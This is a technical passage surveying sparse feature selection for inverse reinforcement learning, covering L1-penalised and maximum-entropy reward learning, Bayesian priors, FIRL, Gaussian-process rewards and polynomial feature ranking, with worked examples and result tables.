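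The L1 limit left a single non-zero weight here because there was only one rival policy. Suppose there are two rivals, and the demonstrator collects one more unit of feature 1 than the first, one more unit of feature 2 than the second, and otherwise matches both. A weight on feature 1 alone would leave the demonstrator tied with the second rival, so the best weights are (0.5, 0.5). A corner solution can have as many non-zero weights as there are rivals, and the algorithm adds a rival in every round. Changing the limit only rescales the weights, as with Rmax, so the user has no way to ask for fewer features.

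Abbeel and Ng don't claim to recover the reward. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, its value is within ε of the demonstrator's under every reward that satisfies their norm assumption, so imitation doesn't require knowing which of those rewards is the true one.

Their grid experiment used sparse weights. They divided a 128×128 grid into 64 blocks, with one feature per block, and gave each block a 90% chance of having no reward. They then ran the algorithm once with all 64 features and once with only the features that had non-zero weights, which they selected themselves using the true reward.

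### Non-negative weights that sum to one

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. They set up a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make this policy compare worst with the demonstrator's. Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then multiplies each weight by a positive factor that is smaller the better the policy does on that feature. Because the factor is positive, no weight becomes zero. The algorithm outputs a mixture of policies, and the weights are the opponent's choices, not estimates of what the demonstrator wants.

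Requiring weights to be non-negative has a larger effect than requiring them to add up to 1, because it assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced these figures. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events, as it did with no demonstrator at all.

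This result is good for someone who wants a safe driver, but it is wrong as an inference about the demonstrator, who wanted to crash. Non-negative weights on these features cannot express that preference. For designers who are unsure of the signs, Syed and Schapire suggest including each feature together with its negative, plus a feature that is always zero. Non-negative weights that add up to 1 can then represent any weights with an L1 norm of at most 1. The opponent can also penalise a departure from the demonstrator in either direction, so the algorithm goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

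The L1 norm does have one benefit that doesn't depend on selecting features. By Hölder's inequality, if every estimated feature expectation is accurate to within ε, the estimated value of a policy is accurate to within ε times the L1 norm of the weights, however many features there are. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With a 10% chance of failure, going from 6 features to 64 multiplies the number of demonstrations required by 1.5 under their bound and by 16 under Abbeel and Ng's published bound. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis would also improve Abbeel and Ng's bound.

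### A likelihood for the demonstrations

Deciding whether to include a feature requires a measure of how well the reward fits the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning provides one by assuming that the demonstrator makes mistakes, and that mistakes are less likely the more reward they lose. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the demonstrator as maximising its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

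For given weights, the model computes "soft" values, which replace the maximum over actions with a smooth version:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The demonstrator then takes action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). If one action's Q-value is higher than another's by 1, the demonstrator is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to take it.

The likelihood is simplest in a world with deterministic moves, a fixed starting state, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. There the probability of a whole trajectory is exp(w·Φ)/Z(w), where Φ is the trajectory's total of each feature and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·Φ) over all possible trajectories. Write μ̂ for the average of Φ over the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is

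L(w) = w·μ̂ − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) with respect to weight j is the average of feature j that the model predicts, μⱼ(w). The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂wⱼ = μ̂ⱼ − μⱼ(w),

the demonstrated feature expectation minus the predicted one. Gleave and Toyer derive the same gradient for worlds with random transitions and discounting. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model predicts, raising that feature's weight improves the fit.

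### The penalty as a tolerance

The L1-penalised version maximises L(w) − λ‖w‖₁. As in the linear program, an entry leaves zero only if the gain is greater than λ per unit. At the best weights,

- if wⱼ is positive, μ̂ⱼ − μⱼ(w) = λ
- if wⱼ is negative, μ̂ⱼ − μⱼ(w) = −λ
- if wⱼ is zero, |μ̂ⱼ − μⱼ(w)| ≤ λ.

Every predicted feature expectation therefore lies within λ of the demonstrated one, and the gap is exactly λ for features with non-zero weights. A feature gets a non-zero weight only when a reward fitted with the other features alone would leave its predicted expectation more than λ from the demonstrated one.

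Choosing the most random behaviour among all those whose feature expectations lie within λ of the demonstrated ones gives the same solution. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, prove this equivalence for probability distributions in general and credit Kazama and Tsujii with this form of the constraint. Their application was mapping where bird species live, with sightings as data and variables such as rainfall as features. The result carries over directly to the deterministic case, with trajectories in place of map locations.

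A squared L2 penalty, (α/2)‖w‖₂², gives the condition μ̂ⱼ − μⱼ(w) = αwⱼ instead. A weight is then zero only if μⱼ(w) exactly equals μ̂ⱼ, so in practice every feature stays in the reward.

A simple algorithm for the L1 version repeats four steps:

1. Compute the soft values and the resulting policy for the current weights.
2. Compute the feature expectations that this policy predicts.
3. Add the demonstrated minus the predicted expectations, times a small step size, to the weights.
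4. Move each weight towards zero by the step size times λ, stopping at zero.

Step 4 produces the exact zeros. Steps 1 and 2 take most of the time, because each round has to solve a planning problem.

### When the zero reward wins

The zero reward explains any behaviour in Ng and Russell's program, but here it makes a definite prediction that the demonstrations can contradict. With all weights at zero, every action in a state is equally likely, provided that all states offer the same number of actions. The zero reward is therefore optimal exactly when every demonstrated feature expectation differs by at most λ from its value under random behaviour. The critical penalty weight λ0 is the largest of these absolute differences.

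Suppose three features have expectations of (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) in the demonstrations and (0.5, 0.45, 0.25) under random behaviour. The mismatches are 0.4, 0.05 and −0.05, so all the weights are zero when λ is at least 0.4. When λ is just below 0.4, only the first feature has a nonzero weight, which is positive.

Further down the path, the result depends on how the features are related. In the simplest case, each feature is either present or absent in a trajectory, and the three features are independent under random behaviour. Each feature's weight is then the change in its log-odds, which gives the following path.

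| λ | Weights | Predicted feature expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.45, 0.25) |
| 0.3 | (0.41, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.45, 0.25) |
| 0.1 | (1.39, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.45, 0.25) |
| 0.02 | (1.99, 0.12, −0.17) | (0.88, 0.48, 0.22) |
| 0 | (2.20, 0.20, −0.29) | (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) |

The weights grow gradually from zero, like lasso coefficients, instead of jumping to a bound. They have a natural size because the model ties it to how consistently the demonstrator behaves. A weight of 2.2 makes the odds of the first feature nine times what they would be under random behaviour. If the demonstrator never made a mistake, the unpenalised weights could grow without limit, but the penalty would keep them finite.

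The penalty also biases the weights it leaves nonzero. At λ = 0.1, the model has the right feature but predicts it in 80% of trajectories, whereas the demonstrator achieved it in 90%.

### The three-state line again

The same penalty can favour different goals under different measures of fit. An example is the maximum-entropy model on the three-state line, with one marker feature per state and a start in state 1. The discounted visit counts for the three states are 1.47, 0.4 and 0.13 under random behaviour, and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the demonstrator. The mismatches (demonstrator minus random) are therefore −0.47, 0.1 and 0.37.

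The critical penalty weight is therefore 0.47. As λ falls below it, the first feature weight to become nonzero is a negative one on state 1, followed by a positive one on state 3 at about λ = 0.25. Just below its own critical penalty weight, Ng and Russell's program returned (0, 0, 1), which gives the agent a reason to reach state 3, whereas the maximum-entropy version gives it a reason to leave state 1.

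The demonstrator's behaviour and the type of penalty are the same in both cases, but the maximum-entropy model counts discounted visits from the starting state, so the start matters most, while Ng and Russell's sum of margins weights every state equally. A user who takes the first feature to get a nonzero weight, as the penalty is relaxed, to be the demonstrator's main goal is relying on how states are weighted as much as on sparsity.

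### Setting the tolerance from sampling error

Reading λ as a tolerance suggests a value for it. Even if the model is right, the averages over a limited number of demonstrations will differ from the true expectations, so there is no reason to match them exactly. Dudík and colleagues set λ just large enough to cover this error. For k features between 0 and 1, m independent samples and a failure probability of δ, they use

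λ = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2m).

With three features, 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this gives λ = 0.15, so only the first feature in the example above would enter. The other two have mismatches of 0.05 and would need at least about 960 demonstrations to enter. The tolerance grows slowly with the number of candidate features, rising only to 0.25 with 10,000 features instead of three.

At this value of λ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected log-likelihood of the fitted weights on new data is at most 2λ‖w*‖₁ worse than that of any other weights w*. Dudík and colleagues compare this with their guarantee for an L2 penalty when only a few features matter. As irrelevant features are added, the L2 bound grows with the square root of their number, while the L1 bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. They caution that the L2 version may do better in practice than its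 bound indicates.

These guarantees concern prediction. Dudík and colleagues note that the L1 penalty favours sparse solutions but don't analyse that tendency in detail, and their theorems don't ensure that the non-zero weights belong to the right features. They also recommend a separate tolerance for each feature, proportional to its standard deviation, because the effect of a single λ on a feature depends on the feature's units.

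### The Laplace prior

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it using the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this approach to obtain a distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. An L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose density for each weight wⱼ is proportional to exp(−|wⱼ|/b). The density has a sharp peak at zero, and b sets its width.

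With m demonstrations, the logarithm of the updated probability is, up to a constant,

m·L(w) − ‖w‖₁/b.

Dividing by m gives the penalised likelihood with λ = 1/(mb), so the most probable weights under a Laplace prior are the L1-penalised ones.

The two readings of λ imply different rates of decrease as data accumulate. Under a fixed prior, λ falls in proportion to 1/m, while under the sampling-error rule it falls in proportion to 1/√m. If both give 0.15 at 100 demonstrations, then at 10,000 the prior gives 0.0015 and the rule gives 0.015, so the prior would admit many more weak features. *Hierarchical Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* presents guidance on choosing λ as an advantage of the constraint view over the formally equivalent prior.

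The equivalence with a Laplace prior also holds only for the single most probable set of weights. The Laplace distribution is continuous, so it gives zero probability to any weight being exactly zero, and so does the posterior. Every weight will therefore be non-zero in each sample from the posterior, and generally in the average of the samples too. Estimating the probability that a feature plays no part requires a prior that puts some probability on a weight of exactly zero.

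### Robot manipulation

Penalised weights found an early use in robotics, where engineers can think of many plausible terms for a robot's cost function (a cost is a negative reward) but don't know which ones a skilled movement reflects. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) used an L1 penalty to select among these terms. The method only requires each demonstration to be better than nearby alternatives, which avoids comparing it with every possible movement of a many-jointed arm. According to the group's project page, *Inverse Optimal Control* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), the researchers used the penalty so that they could specify a broad range of candidate features.

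Kalakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to two problems. The first was to choose among the many joint positions that put a robot's hand in the same place. The second was to learn a cost over whole trajectories, which a motion planner then used for grasping and manipulation. They report that their method outperformed earlier algorithms when there were many dimensions. This supports the method as a whole, but isolating the effect of the penalty would require a comparison with the same method at λ = 0.

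### An elastic net on changes in the weights

An elastic net combines an L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, apply one in a maximum-entropy method that learns from a single demonstration. Their algorithm starts with a small weight of 0.01 on every feature and repeats the following steps:

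1. Find the change in the weights, Δw, that makes the demonstration most probable compared with recent trajectories, minus the penalty λ‖Δw‖₁ + (β/2)‖Δw‖₂².
2. Compute the best trajectory for the new weights with an optimal control solver.
3. Accept the change if this trajectory is closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost. Otherwise try a quarter of the change, up to ten times.

The penalty applies to Δw, so a feature the algorithm leaves alone keeps its weight of 0.01. Mehrdad and colleagues explain that sparse changes let the weights of the most important features change first. This steadies the search, but it doesn't remove features from the final cost. A final weight can still reach exactly zero because the method requires weights to be non-negative, so a large decrease stops at zero.

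In the experiments that used the penalty, λ was 0.000001 and β was 0.01. Once a weight has moved by 0.0001, a hundredth of its starting value, the L2 term penalises further change more strongly than the L1 term. This elastic net therefore behaves almost like a plain L2 penalty for any change of practical size.

In the first tests, a point moved to a target past one, four or five obstacles. Mehrdad and colleagues generated the demonstration from a known cost function, so they could score each learned trajectory by its true cost. Their method's trajectories had true costs 1% above the optimum with one obstacle, 19% with four and 13% with five. The better of two earlier methods was 2% above the optimum with one obstacle and 16% with five, but missed the target with four.

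In the setting with four obstacles, the method failed completely when they removed the penalty, the check in step 3 and the reuse of shortened copies of each trajectory together. Adding the penalty to the version with shortened copies improved the movements, though some still hit obstacles, and the full version did best. The comparison adds or removes the L1 and L2 terms together, but given their sizes, the L2 term probably accounts for most of the penalty's benefit.

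The second test used a simulated seven-jointed arm and 37 features. Mehrdad and colleagues dropped the penalty there and limited each weight to between 0 and 1. They consider regularisation useful when there are few features, whereas the usual argument for an L1 penalty is that it helps most when there are many. The learned movement cost 14% more than the optimum on the original task and twice as much after they moved the goal and obstacles. In the new layout it avoided obstacles that the optimal movement under the true cost function hit. This may make it the better movement, but it also shows that the learned cost function ranks movements differently from the intended one.

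*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to motion-capture recordings of people pointing at targets, with weights that change during the movement. Human data have no known cost function to compare against, so the learned costs have to be tested by how well they predict movement.

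### Choosing λ on held-out demonstrations

With a likelihood, the user can also choose λ from data. The user sets aside some demonstrations, fits the weights to the rest at several values of λ, and keeps the value that gives the held-out demonstrations the highest likelihood. The split should keep each trajectory whole, because neighbouring steps of a trajectory resemble each other. This procedure therefore requires at least two demonstrations.

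This procedure tests prediction in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and even there it can pick the wrong features. If only the first of the three independent features in the earlier example matters to the demonstrator, the true expectations are (0.9, 0.45, 0.25), and the training averages of 0.5 and 0.2 for the two distractor features differ from 0.45 and 0.25 by chance. The next table gives the average log-likelihood of a new demonstration, where higher is better.

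| λ | Features with non-zero weights | Log-likelihood of a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | −1.944 |
| 0.1 | first | −1.612 |
| 0.05 | first | −1.586 |
| 0.026 | all three | −1.582 |
| 0 | all three | −1.588 |

The best λ is about 0.026, which leaves small weights on both distractors. A larger λ would remove them, but it would also shrink the weight of the feature that matters, which would worsen predictions more than the two small wrong weights do. The difference between the third and fourth rows is too small for 100 held-out demonstrations to detect reliably.

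One remedy is to use the penalty only to choose the features, then refit their weights without it before scoring them. The first feature alone then scores −1.576, better than any row of the table, and selecting by held-out likelihood gives the right set. Refitting requires demonstrations that contain some mistakes, because otherwise the unpenalised weights may have no finite best value.

Held-out likelihood is an even poorer guide to how well a reward will work in a changed environment. Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards that fit the same demonstrations often differ only in states that the demonstrator never visited. Held-out demonstrations from the same source rarely include those states either, so they cannot distinguish such rewards. To test transfer, the user would have to hold out an environment, such as the three-state line with state 3 closed.

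## Selecting and constructing features by other means

A penalty on feature weights can only select from the features that the designer has listed. Suppose a driver likes to go fast but slows down near police cars, and the list has one feature for driving fast and one for being near the police. In a linear reward, driving fast adds the same amount everywhere, but this driver's preference requires a positive amount on an empty road and a negative amount near a police car. No weights can express that, whatever the value of λ. The designer can fix this by adding a feature that is 1 only when the driver is both fast and near the police. With a weight of 1 on driving fast and −2 on the combination, driving fast adds 1 to the reward on an empty road and subtracts 1 near the police.

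Listing every such conjunction and letting the penalty choose is infeasible, because the learner would have to compute a feature expectation for each one. With M yes-or-no features, each can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be absent, which gives 3ᴹ conjunctions, the limit that Choi and Kim (2013) give in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the 31 features in their highway test, this is about 600 trillion. Sampling error would be manageable even with a list this long. With 100 demonstrations, the sampling-error rule of Dudík and colleagues sets λ at 0.43, compared with 0.15 for three features. Because of the computation, though, the learner has to build useful combinations as it goes, and it needs some substitute for the penalty to stop it building too many.

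### FIRL

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a large collection of component features, which are simple properties of a state such as "in the right lane". Their algorithm, FIRL, begins with no reward features at all and alternates between two steps:

1. Optimisation: find a reward table that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and lies as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
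2. Fitting: build a regression tree that predicts this table from the component features, and turn each leaf of the tree into a new feature.

A regression tree divides the states into two groups with a yes-or-no question, choosing the question that leaves the rewards within each group most alike. It then divides the groups in the same way. A leaf is a group that the tree doesn't divide further, and the answers that lead to it form a conjunction, such as "near the police and fast".

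The optimisation step can give every state its own reward. It favours rewards that fit the current features but doesn't require an exact fit. Where the features can't explain the behaviour, the rewards depart from that fit, which is a reason to split the tree there. The tree should be no larger than necessary, so splitting can stop once a single reward per leaf explains the demonstrations. The whole procedure can stop when a new round produces the same features as the last.

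The three-state line is small enough to follow this by hand. The two component features are "at the left end" and "at the right end", and every margin must be at least 1, since otherwise the zero reward would fit at once. With no features yet, the closest reward that meets the margin constraints is the one with the smallest sum of squares, (−0.67, −0.17, 0.83). Splitting on the right end groups states with more similar rewards than splitting on the left end does. The averages are −0.42 for states 1 and 2 and 0.83 for state 3. They make moving right optimal everywhere, so the tree stops growing. In the next round, a reward such as (0, 0, 2) meets the margin constraints and is an exact weighted sum of the new features, so nothing changes.

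Komanduru and Honorio's program, with the same margin constraints, returned (−0.5, 0, 1), which adds a negative reward for state 1. A tree's penalty depends on the number of different rewards, not their size, so the large reward needed in state 3 doesn't increase it. The tree is still wrong if the demonstrator wants to be as far right as possible.

Limiting the size of the tree thus takes the place of the penalty, and a component feature that the tree never tests drops out of the reward. As Choi and Kim point out, one drawback is that every state belongs to exactly one leaf and so has only one constructed feature. If a driver has separate preferences over three lanes and four speeds, a linear reward needs seven weights, but a tree may need twelve leaves.

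### The highway comparison

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two demonstrators. Both drive fast, but the "lawful" one avoids high speeds in the right lane and the "outlaw" avoids them near police cars. The comparison methods included Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), which fits a linear reward to the features supplied, and MMPBoost, which does the same and then adds features by training classifiers to separate states on the demonstrated path from states on the path that is optimal under the current reward. The next table gives their published results. The feature distance is the gap between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the demonstrator.

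| Method | Lawful: wrong predictions | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: wrong predictions | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
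| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

On the lawful task, FIRL's rate of wrong predictions is only about four percentage points lower than MMPBoost's, but MMPBoost's feature distance is more than four times as large, and its driver soon slows to speed 1. More than a fifth of FIRL's predictions are still wrong, but most of these errors probably matter little, because its feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's.

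MMPBoost constructs features but cannot discard them, and Levine and colleagues attribute its failure to the many distractor features on the list. To check whether a crude form of selection would help, they started MMPBoost with a single feature and let it add the others only through its classifiers. Version S started with the marker for speed 1, chosen because the other algorithms often drove at that speed by mistake, and version L started with the marker for the middle lane. Version S matched the lawful demonstrator's average speed to three decimal places, but its driver sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful demonstrator avoids. The version trained on the outlaw often sped near police cars.

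The paper's explanation is that the classifiers are trained on only two paths, the demonstrator's and the current best one. A feature that separates these paths may have bad effects elsewhere on the road. FIRL's optimisation step covers every state, so it accounts for those effects. This is plausible, but it means the two methods differ in more than selection, and we can't tell from the table how much selection contributes by itself. An extra row for a linear reward with an L1 penalty would have been useful.

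### Moving the reward to a new environment

A table of rewards covers only the states it lists. Levine and colleagues present transfer as a main use of FIRL, because a user can apply its feature-based reward in any environment where the component features are well defined. Their videos show all the learned drivers on a stretch of highway that differs from the training road. The FIRL driver reproduces the demonstrator's habits there, while the MMPBoost driver goes a short distance and then slows down.

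The same three researchers reached a less favourable conclusion about FIRL a year later, when they gave it imperfect demonstrations. FIRL requires every demonstrated action to be optimal, so it has to find a reward that justifies the mistakes too. On the three-state line, suppose the demonstrator moves right in states 1 and 3 but left in state 2 by mistake. Moving right from 1 requires V₂ ≥ V₁, moving left from 2 requires V₁ ≥ V₃, and moving right from 3 requires V₃ ≥ V₂. All three values must then be equal, so this one mistake leaves only constant rewards, which are useless. In a larger world with many component features, a reward that fits the mistakes may exist, but it will be complicated.

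### Relevance weights in a Gaussian process

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the tree with a smooth function of the features and the strict optimality condition with the maximum-entropy likelihood. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two states are related, given their features x and x′:

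k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σⱼ Λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

The nonnegative relevance weight Λⱼ controls how much feature j matters. If two states differ only in that feature, by 1, their rewards have a correlation of 0.995 when Λⱼ is 0.01 and 0.007 when Λⱼ is 10. When Λⱼ is 0, the feature has no influence on the reward. Because the distance combines all the features, the reward for driving fast can change sign near a police car even if nobody has listed "fast and near a police car" as a feature.

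The algorithm chooses the rewards and relevance weights together. It maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log-probability of the rewards under the Gaussian process, minus two penalties:

½ tr(K⁻²) + Σⱼ log(1 + Λⱼ),

where K is the matrix of kernel values for a chosen set of states.

The logarithm encourages sparse relevance weights. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10, whereas an L1 penalty would increase equally in both cases. Large weights therefore shrink less than they would under an L1 penalty.

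Levine and colleagues found that without the trace term, the objective can grow without limit as the rewards approach zero together with either all the relevance weights or the overall variance β. Zero relevance weights, which the sparsity penalty favours, make the reward constant, and zero variance makes it zero. The trace term excludes both cases because it becomes very large when the rewards of different states can no longer vary independently.

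Their main test world, the objectworld, is a 32×32 grid with randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative within 3 cells of outer colour 1 alone, and zero elsewhere. The demonstrations came from a noisy policy in which worse mistakes were rarer. The score was the true reward an agent loses by following the learned reward, measured on the training grid and on four new ones.

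With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian-process method learned rewards that worked as well as the true one, even as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. In the version with continuous features, the extra colours increase the number of distance features from 4 to 24, and only two of them matter. FIRL did worse and learned an overly complex reward under which the noisy demonstrator would have been optimal.

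In this experiment, Levine and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the highway table, by testing a linear maximum-entropy method with and without a Laplace prior, which is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the weights. The prior improved the results, so selecting features from the list did help. But the linear reward still couldn't represent colour 1 as good near colour 2 and bad otherwise, and the method did worse than the Gaussian process at every task of this kind. On a highway where the demonstrator slowed down near the police, the Gaussian process beat the other methods by a modest margin on the training road with discrete features and by a large one on new roads. They interpret this as a sign that the other methods had fitted the training behaviour using the wrong features.

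They also say that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and that they would expect the ordinary maximum-entropy method to do about as well if it had a good list of linear features. A user can learn from the relevance weights which features matter, but not whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes them, or in what combination.

### A prior over conjunctions

Choi and Kim return to explicit conjunctions but replace the tree with a prior distribution over sets of them. The prior uses the Indian buffet process, which assigns component features to conjunctions one at a time. Component m joins an existing conjunction with a probability equal to the number of earlier components in it, divided by m. It also starts a random number of new conjunctions, α/m on average. Each component is negated with probability 1/2.

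The user sets α, which controls the expected number of conjunctions. For M components, this number is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), so with 31 components and α = 1 it is about four, out of 600 trillion possible conjunctions. Each component also has an on-off switch. Turning it off removes the component from every conjunction, and under the prior most switches are likely to be off. Unlike a Laplace prior, these switches give exclusion a positive probability, so the posterior includes the probability that a component plays no part.

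The algorithm samples from the posterior by proposing small changes, such as flipping one switch or one negation, and accepting more often those that the demonstrations support. The likelihood depends on the optimal value of each action, so testing a change in the reward requires solving the planning problem again.

On a version of the objectworld, where the true reward was 1 near colours 1 and 2 together, −2 near colour 1 alone and 0 elsewhere, Choi and Kim found four features, compared with 21 from FIRL:

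| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2, and within 9 cells of colour 3 |
| 0.51 | not within 9 cells of colour 3 |

The first two rows are the true reward's two conditions, and the other two involve colour 3, a distractor. Near colour 1 alone, the learned reward is −18.82 if colour 3 is also within 9 cells and −11.02 if it isn't, although the true reward is the same. An agent with this reward would usually behave well, but the reward still depends on a distractor even though the prior strongly favours few features.

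When the demonstrator was optimal, their method lost less true reward than FIRL and about as much as the Gaussian process. It did better than both when the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. On the highway, it again did better than FIRL but slightly worse than the Gaussian process.

Choi and Kim also compared their method with others on 500 real trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, over a map with 20,531 road segments. They gave the other methods all the component features, such as road type, speed limit and turn angle, and tested every method on trips left out of training.

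| Method | Correct turns | Share of route distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum entropy, component features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian, component features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The gain over the Bayesian method with component features is 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for routes. Of the nine features that Choi and Kim's method learned, six test a single property, such as a hard left turn or a speed limit above 40 mph, and so hardly needed to be constructed. Taxi drivers' preferences seem to depend mostly on single properties, at least among those on this list. Conjunctions matter a great deal in the objectworld because its designers made the reward depend on one. FIRL and the Gaussian process were left out of this test because they weren't straightforward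 to adapt to trips with different destinations.

### Ranking polynomial features

Continuous control tasks may have no ready list of yes-or-no properties to use as features. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products as candidates. With d variables this gives d + d(d + 1)/2 features, so a pole balanced on a cart, which has four variables, has 14. If a policy matches the demonstrator's expected values for all of these features, the states it visits have the same means and covariances as the demonstrator's.

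Their selection rule relies on the maximum-entropy model, in which the log-probability of a trajectory equals its reward plus a constant. A feature that matters should therefore correlate with log-probability. The rule has three steps:

1. Estimate from the demonstrations how common each state is, and add up the log-probabilities of the states in each trajectory.
2. For each candidate, calculate an F-statistic, which measures how well that feature alone predicts this total.
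3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and fit their weights by maximum entropy.

Selection involves no planning, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. The next table shows the average true reward of the resulting policies (higher is better).

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500 |
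| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Random selection | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Hand-picked | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500 |
| Selected by F-statistic | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500 | −73.5 |

Feature selection made a large difference on CartPole. On the other two tasks, keeping every candidate feature gave almost the same reward, although the selected features matched the demonstrator's state distribution more closely.

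The rule can reject the feature that defines a task if that feature never varies across demonstrations. In CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and an expert collects the full 500 every time. A feature that counted those steps would be identical in every perfect demonstration, so it could not correlate with anything and the rule would reject it. The rule succeeded on CartPole anyway, probably because squares and products describe which states the demonstrator usually visits, and an agent rewarded for staying in those states keeps the pole up. The result is good imitation but weak evidence about the goal. The rule would also ignore collisions if none of the demonstrators ever crashed, because a collision feature would not vary either.

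A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), adds some poor trajectories and assigns them low probabilities. These are meant to reduce overfitting, but they should also help with the blind spot, because a feature whose value is the same for all experts can now vary across the data. The candidate features include third-order terms, and the tasks involve simulated walking and running robots. On Walker2d, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true reward of 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-picked features and 4,242 for the demonstrator. The learned reward had 16 parameters, compared with 609 for the neural-network rewards in the adversarial baselines.

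With so few parameters, a user can adjust the reward by hand. Changing the weight of one component moved the HalfCheetah robot's average forward speed from 0.12 up to 0.17 or down to 0.09, though the speeds varied by about as much within each setting. Neither paper tests an L1 penalty on the same candidates, so it is unclear whether ranking by correlation is any better.

### Choosing among whole feature sets

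*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) chooses between sets of features instead of judging each feature separately. For each set, the method finds the best weights and then adds two numbers. It picks the set with the lowest total.

If the demonstrator's policy is optimal, small changes to its parameters don't change its return to first order, so the gradient of the return is zero. The measure of fit is therefore the average size of the estimated gradient over the demonstrations, and smaller is better. A reward of zero would make the gradient zero for any policy, so Qu and colleagues require the reward weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

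The other number measures complexity. It is twice an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs. For a linear reward, the bound grows with the number and size of the features and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so larger feature sets become acceptable as data accumulate. The user has no λ to tune, but the choice of units affects the selection. Measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger, which raises the bound.

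In their simulation, the true reward was quadratic in the state and the action. The candidates were five nested feature sets, from linear terms alone (set 1) to cubic terms in both state and action (set 5). Set 3 was the smallest that contained the true reward. With 1,000 trajectories, it had the lowest average total over 50 trials, though individual trials occasionally chose set 1 or 2. However, the designers had already arranged the features in a helpful order. Set 3 also includes linear terms that the true reward doesn't use, and choosing a whole set can't remove them.

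### Rewards written by a language model

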